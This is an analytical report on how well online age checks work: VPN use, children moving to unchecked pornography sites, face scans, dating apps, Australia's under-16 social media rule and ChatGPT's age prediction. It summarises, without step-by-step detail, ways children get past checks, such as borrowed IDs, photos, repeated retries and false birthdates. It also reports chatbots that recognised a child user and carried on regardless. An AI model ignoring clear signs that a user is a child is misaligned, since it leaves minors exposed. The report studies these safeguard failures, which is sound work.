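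The evidence behind this decision may soon be out of date. The UK plans to stop social media companies from offering their services to under-16s from spring 2027, which would give many more children a reason to try a VPN. The government has promised an update within a year of the restrictions starting and says it will go further if circumvention becomes a significant problem. A VPN alone may not help a child whose account already has her real age, but it could help her open a new one if the platform checks only people who appear to be in the UK.

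### Children who tried one site after another

A child who meets an age check on one pornography site can also look for another site. To measure this, Ofcom put tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14. The software recorded each child's visits to websites and apps for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. This method doesn't rely on children admitting what they did, although a child who knows about the software may behave differently.

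In a month, 8% of the 701 children on the panel, or about 56, visited a pornography service. Ofcom counted any visit of at least one second, even if the child saw only a request to prove their age. Half of them visited only services with age checks. The other half, 4% of the panel, visited services where pornography was freely available and most likely saw some.

Most visits were short, with 65% lasting under ten seconds and 87% under 30 seconds. Ofcom reads this as a sign that checks often stopped children. It could also mean that children were moving quickly through sites to find one that would let them in. One 14-year-old boy visited 15 services in a single session, switching between them and a search engine for 25 minutes. He ended on a page of an unchecked site, where he stayed for 1 minute 35 seconds. His session would have added many short visits to the total, even though he eventually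 reached a site that let him in.

The children visited 257 different services, 47% of which had no age check. This is a share of services, not of visits or children, so it doesn't mean that a child had a 47% chance of getting in. Most children who visited an unchecked service probably also visited a checked one. Ofcom reports that 7% of the panel visited at least one service with checks and 4% visited only such services, so about 3% visited both kinds.

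Search engines make unchecked sites easy to find. Of the children who visited pornography services, 62% came directly from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom ran general searches for pornography without logging in, a third of first-page results on one search engine and just over half on another led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK users.

Some of the panel had also taken part in an earlier phase of the study, before the July 2025 duties, but only five children visited pornography services in both phases. Their visits to Pornhub, which added checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to 8. Four of the five visited more services in the second phase than in the first, and one boy went from using only Pornhub to visiting 25 services. This is consistent with displacement, but the children were also several months older, and five are too few to show how common it is.

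The tracker also missed some VPN use. According to Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement*, turning on a personal VPN on an Apple mobile device automatically switched the tracker off, so it may have stopped recording children when they used one to get past an age check. The study is therefore more informative about children who looked for unchecked sites than about those who hid their location.

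### Where the adult sites' visitors went

Traffic data cover far more people than the tracking study, but don't separate children from adults. Ofcom used Similarweb's estimates to follow 58 pornography services from April 2025 to January 2026. Daily visitors fell sharply at the services that introduced checks in July. Average traffic stayed broadly stable at the 17 services that never introduced checks, although 10 gained visitors and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000.

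If most of the people who left sites with checks had moved to these 17 services, the services' combined traffic should have grown much more. Estimated visitors fell by roughly a third across about 21,000 adult services, so switching between services doesn't explain the whole decline at sites with checks. Some people probably watched less. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of adults who watched pornography said they had cut down since the checks began. Others may have used VPNs and gone uncounted, because Similarweb's figures miss people who were already connected to one when they started browsing.

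A fixed group of 58 services also leaves out sites that became popular later. In June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services in the UK had checks, up from 41 in August 2025. But Ofcom says the number has fallen steadily since January, as services without checks have become more popular. In its analysis, at most 25% of the services with the least traffic had checks, compared with around 90% of the larger ones.

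The same thing seems to have happened in the United States, where many states have passed age-check laws for adult sites. Ofcom cites two 2026 papers on site visits, *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by Brown, Davis and Pope, and *Are you 18?* by Agarwal and colleagues. Both found that users shifted from sites with age checks to sites without them. A 2023 study of web searches by Lang and colleagues compared places with such laws to a statistical model of what would have happened without them. It found that the laws may have reduced searches for sites that complied and strengthened sites that didn't.

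The American research supports the view that displacement follows age checks outside the UK too. But Ofcom describes it as covering users in general, so it can't show how many minors moved or how many gave up when they met a check.

Enforcement can reduce the number of unchecked sites available to children. Ofcom has opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since added age checks or blocked UK visitors. Ofcom says it prioritises sites that gain users by not checking ages, which should make it less profitable to attract users this way, but there are thousands of other sites.

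### What carries over to AI companion apps

The pornography findings probably apply best to companion apps that mainly offer sexual chat. A teenager turned away by one can search for another, as the boy in Ofcom's study did. Small companies may again be less likely to pay for age checks, and some of their apps may have weaker protections of other kinds too. Ofcom's rates can't be used to estimate how many teenagers would switch apps, because they cover 8- to 14-year-olds visiting pornography sites, and we don't know how many teenagers want a companion chatbot enough to look for a second one.

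Users also have more to lose by changing companion apps. One pornography site is much like another to someone without an account, but a girl who has talked to the same character for six months would lose that history and perhaps the character too. That might lead her to give up or to lie about her age to stay. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is a closer test of this than age checks on any pornography site.

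A general chatbot with a teen mode gives teenagers less reason to leave altogether. If ChatGPT refuses Nora a romantic roleplay, she might open a companion app for that and keep using ChatGPT for school. Her use of ChatGPT would barely fall, so its traffic would be a poor measure of how much activity had moved to other apps.

A pornography site that serves UK visitors without checking their ages is breaking the law, while DSIT says the Online Safety Act covers most of the chatbots children use but misses some because of the way they work. For now, a teenager could leave a chatbot that checks ages for one that has no legal duty to.

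The government plans to change this by barring under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content and stopping other chatbots from offering children sexual roleplay. It will also require chatbots to give under-18s regular breaks, and regulations will set out the details. VPNs could then matter more for AI products than they do today, at least where a company applies the breaks only to people who appear to be in the UK.

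## Do face scans and identity checks stop teenagers?

Face scans and identity checks stop some teenagers, but nobody has measured how many. In a UK survey, 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got around a strong age check in the past year. Yet leading dating apps drew the same share of older teenagers before and after checks were introduced, and most Australian under-16s still use social media platforms that are legally required to try to keep them from holding accounts. None of these figures is about an AI product, though ChatGPT uses the same kinds of checks for users who want to leave its teen mode.

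### From a photograph to a decision

Facial age estimation software first finds the face in the picture and discards the rest. It then passes the face to a neural network, a program that has learned which patterns tend to go with which ages from many photographs of people of known age. The network estimates an age, such as 19.4, and the service compares it with a threshold. Some products return only a yes or no on whether the person appears to meet the age the law requires.

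The software can give estimates several years apart for two people born on the same day, and a poor camera can shift the estimate further. A two-year error won't put a 40-year-old on the wrong side of an age limit of 18, but it can for a 17-year-old. Wrong decisions therefore cluster near the limit even if the software is equally accurate at every age.

Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues note in *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) that even the best systems make errors in both directions, especially at ages close to the legal limit. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, considers age estimation sound well away from the threshold of 16, but found that it had put some 14- and 15-year-olds at 16 or over, according to Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety*.

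### Moving the threshold from 18 to 25

To illustrate how much difference a challenge age can make, suppose that the software's estimates for people of any one age form a bell curve centred on their true age, with a standard deviation of three years. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within three years of the true age. The three-year figure is an assumption, not a measurement of any product.

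A girl of exactly 17 passes a threshold of 18 if the software overestimates her age by at least one year, which is a third of a standard deviation. That happens 37% of the time. To pass a threshold of 25, the software must overestimate her age by at least eight years, or about 2.7 standard deviations, which happens 0.4% of the time.

| True age (illustrative) | Judged 18 or over | Judged 21 or over | Judged 25 or over |
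|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% | 5% |
| 30 | Almost all | Almost all | 95% |

With a threshold of 25, the service sends 95% of its 20-year-olds to a second check, and some of them will leave instead of finding their passport. This may be why few services set the threshold that high. Just under two-thirds of the services in Ofcom's sample that used facial age estimation had a challenge age, and the most common was 21.

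The 0.4% is also only the share of 17-year-olds who pass the face scan. The rest go to the second check, so the overall result depends mostly on how well that check works. If one in ten of them passed it with somebody else's document, about 10% of 17-year-olds would get adult access.

The example also assumes a single attempt. If the girl had an independent 37% chance of passing on each attempt at a threshold of 18, three attempts would give her a 75% chance of passing at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because the software scans the same face each time, so her chances would rise more slowly. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on the first three months of Australia's under-16 rule, found that some platforms had let children repeat the same check until it estimated their age at 16 or over. Rintoul reports in *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social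 media ban* that one app allowed 24 attempts in a day. Some of the services in Ofcom's sample limit retries or make users wait between them.

eSafety also criticised platforms whose messages encouraged children to take an age check even though they had already given an age under 16. A platform that does this has a true birthdate on file and gives its software a chance to overrule it by mistake.

ChatGPT could have the same problem. A 17-year-old's chances of leaving the teen mode depend heavily on whether Persona applies a challenge age to selfies and how many attempts it allows. The same software would also probably let through more minors per thousand checks on ChatGPT than on a dating app, because a larger share of the people taking the check are likely to be minors. ChatGPT's check is mainly for users already in the teen mode, while most people who scan their face for a dating app are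 presumably adults.

### What liveness detection adds

A challenge age doesn't help when a teenager shows the camera someone else's face. If a 15-year-old presents a picture of a 45-year-old man, the software may estimate the man's age correctly and let the teenager through. Liveness detection is meant to catch this, for instance by asking for a short video instead of a still. It can't help with a 17-year-old who looks 22, because she is showing her own live face. A service that uses face scans therefore needs both safeguards, and even together they don't stop a parent from taking the check for a child.

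Of the 29 services in Ofcom's sample that used facial age estimation, 25 said they had liveness detection and two more asked for a video selfie. The other two were considering it.

If a teenager borrows someone else's genuine ID, photo-ID matching software should detect that the photograph doesn't match the face at the camera. A forged ID may carry a matching photograph, so the software also has to check whether the document is genuine. Most services that offered photo-ID matching gave Ofcom little explanation of how they did this check.

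Some children get past these checks. In the Internet Matters survey described earlier, 6% of children said they had used someone else's ID in the past two months, and 3% said they had used a random photo to pass a facial age check. The survey doesn't show which safeguards those services had switched on, and companies that sell age checks say the safeguards determine whether these methods work.

### Can computer vision do the job at all?

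McIlroy-Young (2025), in *The Folly of AI for Age Verification*, argues that face scans can't stop teenagers, at least with current technology. The paper compares age estimation with two similar uses of computer vision, facial recognition and the remote proctoring software that watches people taking exams at home. Despite years of development and strong customer demand for better versions, both still tend to work less well for people with darker skin, and remote proctoring prevents cheating much less effectively than a human in the room. McIlroy-Young expects age estimation to have the same faults because it depends on the same kind of images and models.

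Some of these faults would mainly hurt adults. When a picture is dark or blurred, the software's result is uncertain and the service is likely to reject the user, so people with cheap cameras will fail more often. Other faults would help minors. A service can't always confirm that an image came from a real camera pointed at a real person, and users can learn over time which tricks work on a particular model. Models also lose accuracy as the world changes, and even new hairstyles can affect them. McIlroy-Young thinks it would be hard to fix all of this for less than it costs to check government identity documents.

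The paper contains no tests of age estimation software, so its claim that minors will easily get around the software is a prediction based on other systems. The text also defines a "false positive" as an adult classed as a minor, but a table uses the term for the opposite error, a minor who fools the camera.

The Age Verification Providers Association, which speaks for the testing industry, told Ofcom that it had seen users try forged documents and artificial faces, but that these typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened its safeguards. It says such attacks are few, though it accepts that new ones can appear quickly and that social media helps people copy them. The Australian government commissioned a trial of age assurance before its under-16 rule took effect. The trial's report claimed that the technology could work privately, efficiently and effectively, but Nansen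 and colleagues point out that a partner from the age assurance industry wrote it.

The association's defence is difficult to test, because if every successful deception shows that the safeguards were weak, nothing would count as a failure of the technology. But McIlroy-Young's objection is to face scans used alone. With a challenge age of 25 and a document check behind it, the software only has to recognise people who are clearly adults and send everyone else to the document check. It doesn't have to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, which it does badly.

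A careful service can probably make face scans much harder to beat, as the association says, but McIlroy-Young is right to doubt that services will do so. More than a third of the services in Ofcom's sample that used facial age estimation had no challenge age, including some that had bought the software from a specialist company.

The objection about bias still applies. Nansen and colleagues cite evaluations by the US standards agency NIST, which found that the performance of face-analysis systems varies between demographic groups and that skin tone plays a part in some of the errors. An adult whom the software judges too young can usually show a document instead, but some adults don't have one. Only two services gave Ofcom accuracy figures broken down by characteristics such as gender or skin tone. Services generally described the differences they found as modest, but Ofcom was concerned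 that too many relied on their suppliers' tests without seeing the data behind them.

### What 69 million checks can show

The 32 services in Ofcom's sample completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, compared with 3 million in the previous six months. The UK total is higher, since the count covers only these services and some gave no data for December. One adult who visits three sites may have taken three checks, so the count doesn't measure how many people were checked. Face scans were the most common method on pornography services, where they made up 68% of completed checks from July to November.

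On average, 57.8% of the users who completed a check were classed as adults. Many of the other 42% may have been adults who looked younger than the challenge age, and Ofcom can't tell how many went on to pass a second check. The 42% therefore isn't a measure of how many minors the checks stopped.

Surveys of teenagers come closer to measuring how many get around age checks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Ofcom asked 13- to 17-year-olds about checks that involve, for example, credit card details, photo ID or a face scan. Of these teenagers, 16% said they knew how to get around such checks, and 5% said they had done so in the past 12 months.

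That 5% is far below the 32% in the Internet Matters survey, probably mainly because that survey also counted getting past birthdate boxes. The comparison suggests strong checks are harder to get around, but it exaggerates the difference because Ofcom's 5% is a share of all teenagers, including those who never faced a strong check or never wanted what was behind it. If only half of all teenagers had faced one, the rate among that half would be 10%.

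As with the VPN surveys, some teenagers may not have admitted to breaking a rule. The figure also doesn't separate the ways of getting around a check, so it could include teenagers who used an adult's account without having their face scanned. Ofcom concludes that it has no reliable evidence, from large enough samples, of how common circumvention is.

### Teenagers on dating apps

In May 2025, before the UK's child safety duties took effect, 12% of internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three dating apps with the most users. In December, the figure was also 12%. Ofcom used data from Ipsos iris, a panel whose members let software record the apps and websites they use, so the figures don't depend on what teenagers are willing to admit.

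A visit doesn't prove that a teenager got in, since opening an app and reaching the age check would count as one. But visitors of this age spent an average of between one and four hours on each app that December, much longer than an age check should take. Ofcom says only that some of them may have got in.

The samples were small, with 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December, so the December figure of 12% represents about 14 people. In a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be roughly six percentage points either way. This is only a rough guide, because Ipsos combines its panel with other data. The checks could have reduced teenage use by several points without the change showing in the figures, but they are unlikely to have cut it to almost nothing.

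The checks were also weak. Most of the four dating services in Ofcom's sample relied on face scans with no challenge age, and two had no liveness detection. All four have since begun to improve their checks, so the December figure is little evidence of how well stricter checks would work.

The dating services' own records seem much more encouraging. Of the users who completed a check between July and November 2025, the services later identified under 0.04% as under 18, through reports from other users or automated detection. This figure doesn't measure the share of minors who got through, because it counts only those who were detected.

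Suppose a million people pass a dating app's age check and the app later identifies 400 of them (0.04%) as minors. Those 400 could be 80% of 500 minors who got through or 4% of 10,000, and the app's records would look the same either way. To work out how many minors passed the check, Ofcom would need to know what share of them the apps later detect, which it can't get from the records.

The 0.04% and the 12% also have different denominators. The first is a share of everyone who took a check, presumably mostly adults, while the second is a share of 15- to 17-year-olds. The two figures are compatible because those teenage visitors could be a small part of an app's users even if all of them had passed a check. Ofcom recognises that the low number of later detections may mean that the apps rarely find the minors they have let in.

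### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia has tried strong age checks on the largest scale, though for social media, not chatbots. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. eSafety has concentrated on ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online* notes that the law doesn't punish children or their parents. The law applies only to accounts, so children can still watch videos without logging in.

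"Reasonable steps" has no fixed definition. eSafety looks at everything a platform has done, given the kind of service it runs and what is technically feasible, and the courts ultimately decide. eSafety cannot prove a breach just by showing that some children still have accounts, according to its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*.

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, and more than 300,000 others by early March. These figures count accounts, not children, and many children had several accounts, including some they no longer used.

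Surveys show a smaller change. eSafety found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% just before the rule to 42.1% in the spring, a drop of about a fifth. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the second figure comes from a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, 81.5% of whom had used at least one restricted platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account.

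Parents reported a larger fall. In eSafety's survey of 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds in January and February 2026, 49.7% said their child had an account before the rule and 31.3% said their child had one afterwards. That sample includes younger children, and parents may not know about every account.

An independent study in the *British Medical Journal* also found that 85% of teenagers were still using the platforms. Press reports differ on the ages it covered. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, gives 12 to 15, while *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, gives 12 to 17, which would include teenagers old enough to have accounts legally.

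### What Australian teenagers learned about the checks

Nansen and colleagues spoke to 15 Australians aged 12 to 16 in five focus groups between December 2025 and February 2026, just after the rule took effect. They recruited through school newsletters, kept younger and older children in separate groups, and met each group for up to an hour. The participants mostly thought the rule was unfair and ineffective. They described the checks as easy to get around and enforcement as uneven across platforms.

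Fifteen volunteers can't show how common circumvention is, but their descriptions help explain how it spreads. They learned how a check worked by trying it, found where it failed, and told their friends. Nansen and colleagues call this "sneaking", after the "phreaking" of the 1960s, when young enthusiasts worked out how to imitate the telephone network's control tones to make free calls. The teenagers did it to keep using their accounts and, like most phreakers, not as a protest.

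If knowledge spreads this way, a weakness that one teenager finds may be widely known at school within days. A supplier's tests before launch would miss this, as would a survey taken in the first few weeks.

The authors conclude that the problems are really social and hard to solve with technical controls. Their comparison with phreaking gives some reason to doubt this. Phreaking declined in the 1980s because telephone companies moved the control signals off the voice line, so the tones no longer worked. Platforms can likewise fix a check that accepts a photograph or allows unlimited retries, though they have no such fix for an older brother who is willing to sit in front of the camera.

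### Children whom nobody asked

Most of the Australian children who kept their accounts may not have needed to know any of this. Among parents whose child still had an account, 66.8% told eSafety that the platform hadn't yet asked the child to verify their age. More than half of children gave the same explanation, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* (2026). The Australian figures are therefore poor evidence about whether face scans work, because they mainly show what happens when platforms don't use them.

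The government blames the companies. A law passed in September 2026 doubled the maximum penalty and gave eSafety wider powers to collect evidence. In October, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected eSafety to take Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to court, as The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* reported. In November, the High Court heard challenges to the rule from Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project, which argued that it interferes with political communication.

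A platform that doesn't check every user has to choose whom to check, and a child can avoid being chosen by giving a false birthdate. eSafety says some of the accounts that platforms missed at first had a stated age over 16. ChatGPT can also miss children who lie about their age, unless its age prediction identifies them.

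## Can software tell that a user who claims to be an adult is a teenager?

Software can often tell, but a correct guess doesn't always change how the product behaves. In one experiment, five popular chatbots placed the user under 13 at least 93% of the time after the user stated a child's age, birthday or school year, but none ended the conversation. OpenAI built a separate system, called age prediction, to move minors with adult accounts into ChatGPT's teen mode. In 2026, testers posed as young teenagers for a week on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and the accounts stayed in the adult version.

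We don't know how often age prediction works on real teenagers. OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rate. The press has reported that the software at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, but without the details needed to interpret the figure. These sources all concern AI products, though, while most of the figures for false birthdates, VPNs and face scans do not.

### How weak clues add up

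OpenAI uses age prediction to detect minors who give a false birthdate. The signals it uses, such as the account's age, its hours of activity and the general topics of conversation, are weak on their own. An account that is inactive during school hours could belong to a pupil or a teacher, and a question about fractions could come from either of them or from a parent. Such software usually combines many signals into a score that estimates how likely the user is to be a minor. The company chooses a cut-off, and accounts that score above it get the teen mode.

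The clues take time to collect, because a weekly routine doesn't show in one afternoon and topics build up slowly. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), the study of five chatbots, found that a single hint of a child's age, such as a maths question from the right school year, led to a correct guess 19% of the time. After six hints in the same chat, the rate rose to 42%.

The delay matters because a teenager may have adult access in the meantime. Ofcom expects social media services that rely on this kind of software to protect every user they haven't yet determined to be an adult, including users who have said they are over 18. ChatGPT instead treats users who say they are adults as adults until the software flags them.

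As with face scans, the hardest cases are users close to the age limit, and observing them for longer may not help much. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same class may ask the same questions at the same hours. A single accuracy figure for all minors would hide this, because software that caught 80% of minors overall might catch nearly all the 13-year-olds but only half the 17-year-olds.

### What a cut-off does to 10 million accounts

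Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million accounts claim to belong to adults but 1 million of them belong to minors. If the software catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it misses 200,000 minors and wrongly flags 450,000 adults.

The software moves 800,000 minors into the teen mode and leaves 200,000 in the adult version. It also wrongly moves 5% of the 9 million adults, or 450,000. Adults make up 36% of the 1.25 million accounts it moves.

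The company could change these results by changing the cut-off, without improving the software. The table shows rough results for different cut-offs, assuming that the scores of minors and adults each form a bell curve of the same width.

| Cut-off (illustrative) | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors left in the adult version | Adults as a share of accounts moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
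| High | 56% | 1% (90,000) | 440,000 | 14% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% (450,000) | 200,000 | 36% |
| Low | 95% | 20% (1.8 million) | 50,000 | 65% |

Going from the middle cut-off to the low one protects another 150,000 minors but misclassifies another 1.35 million adults, or nine adults for each minor. That might be acceptable if adults can correct the mistake with a quick selfie. It is harder to defend if the check isn't available on their accounts, or if they have no document to show when the selfie fails.

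The results also depend on how many minors lie. If only 200,000 of the 10 million accounts belonged to minors, the software would catch 160,000 of them at the middle cut-off and flag 490,000 adults, so about 75% of the accounts it moved would belong to adults. Calculating how many people are in the wrong version therefore requires the number of minors with adult accounts as well as both error rates.

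The count of 200,000 missed minors could also change. The software keeps running, so it may catch some of them later, and it may also flag more adults. Some of the 800,000 minors it caught may get through the identity check that lets adults leave the teen mode. If 5% did, 40,000 would return to the adult version, and OpenAI would no longer run predictions on their accounts.

### The reported 12%

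The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI's software was at one point misidentifying minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder gives the same figure but also relies on the Journal, so it isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

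Both articles combine the 12% with an estimate of about 100 million under-18 users a week, and conclude that millions of teenagers could have reached the erotic chats OpenAI was planning to offer adults. Twelve percent of 100 million is 12 million, which is probably too high because teenagers who give their real age at sign-up normally get the teen mode without any prediction. The software matters mainly for teenagers who claimed to be adults, and the articles don't say how many did.

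On the other hand, the software may miss more than 12% of the teenagers who lied. The articles don't say which accounts OpenAI used to measure the error. If it used teenagers who had given their real birthdates, the test was too easy. The software uses stated age as one of its signals, which would have helped it identify those teenagers but would mislead it about a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19.

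The figure also doesn't include how many adults the software wrongly flagged as minors. Missing 12% of minors would be impressive if it flagged only 1% of adults, but much less so if it flagged 20%. Both rates have probably changed since the rollout began, because OpenAI said then that it would keep refining the model.

### Chatbots that recognise a child and carry on

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested whether chatbots detect that a user is a child, and what they do next. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 scripted chats with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. In 720 chats, the script imitated a child aged 5, 7, 9 or 11. The rest imitated teenagers and adults for comparison. All five services ban under-13s, although Google makes an exception for accounts that a parent supervises.

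Some messages stated the child's age, birthday or school year, while others only hinted at the child's age through schoolwork, favourite programmes or misspellings. Some chats contained one clue, and others went through the whole list. After each message, the script prompted the chatbot to guess the user's age. At the end, it requested a short poem about dogs to test whether the chatbot would still answer.

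| Imitated user | Right age group, one clue in the chat | Right age group, several clues in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13, age or school year stated | 93% | 99% |
| Under 13, hints only | 19% | 42% after the sixth hint |
| 13 to 17, hints only | 78% | 87% |
| 18 or over, hints only | 79% | 99% |

In the low figures for children who only hinted at their age, a guess of 14 for an 11-year-old counted as wrong, and so did a refusal to guess. The figures therefore don't mean that the chatbots took these children for adults. The limit for a teen mode is 18, so a guess of 14 would still correctly place the child under the limit.

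The results for teenagers are more relevant to users who claim to be adults, but they are probably too optimistic. The researchers chose hints that are typical of the age group, such as a question about studying for an Advanced Placement exam, which American pupils take in high school. Real teenagers also ask for things that adults ask for, such as recipes and help with spreadsheets.

No chatbot ended any of the 720 chats with a supposed child. In two chats, the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult but didn't mention needing a parent's permission to use the service. The researchers call this pattern "willful ignorance". In one chat, ChatGPT calculated from a birthday that the user was 5, then guessed 16 in its next reply. Other chatbots used childish language with young users while insisting that the users were older.

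These examples have simpler explanations. Language models often contradict themselves, and a chatbot can copy a child's style without estimating an age. How often the chatbots agreed to guess the user's age is better evidence. When the user gave only hints, the chatbots guessed in 61–73% of cases if the hints suggested a teenager or an adult, but in only 46–52% if they suggested a child. The companies may have trained their models to be tactful and avoid telling people that they sound like children, but such models would not be much use as an age gate.

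The chatbots failed to act even though they were able to. The researchers built a demonstration version with Google's Gemini 3 model and instructed it to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended 59 of the 60 chats in which the child's only clue was a stated age or school year, but only 6 of the 72 in which the only clue was a hint.

The study still provides little evidence about age prediction in ChatGPT. The researchers didn't log in, so OpenAI had no account to classify and no history to study. OpenAI also didn't announce the rollout until 20 January 2026, when much of the testing was probably over.

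### A week of claiming to be 13

Common Sense Media, an American research and advocacy group, tested age prediction more directly for its October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens. Its testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they started more than 160 chats and talked about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* puts the total at 982 prompts.

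The testers also said outright that they were in middle school and 13 years old. ChatGPT repeated the age correctly in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version and nobody received a request to verify their age. Common Sense Media warns that parents who see such a reply may think the teen protections are on.

Common Sense Media says the accounts were registered with an age of 19 and the younger age came up only in conversation. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* instead describes the testers as giving the younger age when they created the accounts, which would be a more basic failure because it wouldn't involve age prediction.

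ChatGPT can repeat a user's age without acting on it because the language model reads the conversation and writes the reply, while separate age-prediction software classifies the account. OpenAI says age prediction may consider the "general topics" a user talks about, but doesn't say that an age stated in a chat overrides the one given at sign-up.

A single sentence is a poor reason to move an account to teen mode, because the user might be a father typing a question for his daughter or a novelist writing in a child's voice. These explanations become less likely when messages from the same account mention middle school, puberty and being 13 over several days.

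OpenAI disputed the whole assessment. It told Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026) that the testing didn't accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice, and that most of it may have finished before parental controls were fully active. The second objection applies to a separate part of the assessment, which tested alerts to parents, and doesn't explain why accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version. OpenAI didn't mention age prediction in its statement.

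Common Sense Media gave OpenAI a draft to check for factual errors before publication. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that the testers also confirmed with OpenAI that the teen features were fully live, and that the testers stood by their findings. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety, so it may judge harshly. But its testing institute takes money from the OpenAI Foundation and, according to Business Today, from companies whose products it evaluates, so it has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

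The test shows that saying "I'm 13" doesn't reliably trigger the teen mode, even after a week. It also casts doubt on OpenAI's promise to default to a safer experience when it has incomplete information about a user's age. Common Sense Media doesn't specify whether the accounts were new. If they were, OpenAI had very little information about them beyond a stated age of 19 and many messages about middle school.

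A week is too short to show how often age prediction catches real teenagers, though. The 982 prompts aren't 982 separate tests, because they came from only several accounts and the software classifies whole accounts. If there were five accounts, and the software normally moved 20% of such accounts within a week, there would still be a 33% chance that it moved none of them. Adults posing as 13-year-olds may also use ChatGPT differently from real 13-year-olds, and months of account history might have changed the result.

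A better test would spend several months following thousands of accounts whose owners' ages are known, and count both kinds of error. OpenAI is in the best position to run one because it has birthdates or estimated ages for users who have been through Persona's check. Those users aren't typical, though, since many are adults OpenAI had wrongly flagged. Common Sense Media says outsiders don't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who gave a false age, and its own week of testing answers only a small part of that question.

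### Comparing head counts on social media

Ofcom can demand figures that outside testers can't get. It asked four social media services that use age prediction how many users they were applying child protections to. It then compared their answers with its own estimates, based on several sources, of how many children use each service.

The services' numbers didn't always match Ofcom's, and some were consistently lower. Ofcom says this may mean that some services have failed to detect a significant proportion of the children using them. All four services said they might also ask for a face scan, a document or another check when the software was unsure of a user's age, so some of the numbers were lower even though these checks were available. Ofcom doesn't publish the size of the gaps.

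Some of the difference may come from how children were counted. Ofcom's estimates include children who use a service without logging in, while the services mostly counted accounts. About a third of YouTube's child users had no profile of their own in 2024, so a count of accounts there could miss about a third of the children even if the software classified every account correctly. Two of the four services told Ofcom that they keep sensitive content from anyone who isn't logged in, which would protect those children without detecting them.

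Protecting as many users as there are children on a service doesn't prove that the software works. Suppose that 1 million children use a service and it protects 1 million users, but 300,000 of those protected are adults. Then 300,000 children are still getting the adult version. So while a low count is a warning sign, a matching count isn't much reassurance.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts age prediction only in a supporting role. According to Ofcom, the regulator lets services use it to find under-13s who have got past a robust age gate, if the services can show that it is necessary, proportionate and effective. A service that bans under-13s shouldn't use it to make up for a weak or missing age gate.

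ChatGPT also bans children under 13, but its age gate only asks for a birthdate, which nobody checks. The regulator's reasoning seems to count against relying on age prediction to keep these children out. OpenAI mainly uses age prediction to separate adults from users under 18, and the only result its help page lists for a flagged account is teen mode. A ten-year-old who claimed to be 19 might therefore be flagged and still end up in a product meant for 13- to 17-year-olds.

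### Misplaced adults and teenagers who leave too early

Adults began complaining about age prediction soon after it arrived. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen mode. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage subjects might cause the errors, but it had no data from OpenAI to confirm this. The article quotes complaints from Reddit and gives no error rate, so it shows that the errors happen but not how often.

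Complaints are also a biased measure of accuracy. An adult wrongly placed in the teen mode finds out when ChatGPT refuses a request and then has a reason to complain, while a 15-year-old in the adult version has good reason to keep quiet. If OpenAI adjusted its cut-off in response to complaints, it would tend to let more minors through.

Some adults object more to verifying their age than to being mistaken for a teenager. One of the Reddit users said they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Where the option is available, OpenAI also offers verification to adults who don't want software to predict their age from their habits, but this means letting Persona analyse their face or passport.

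An account can also leave teen mode too early. According to OpenAI's help page, an account leaves the mode when ChatGPT "determines" that the user is 18 or older, or when a verified birthdate shows it. If a 16-year-old's account leaves by mistake, her parents can't correct it themselves. On its page about what changes when a user turns 18, OpenAI tells parents that only the teenager can complete the age check.

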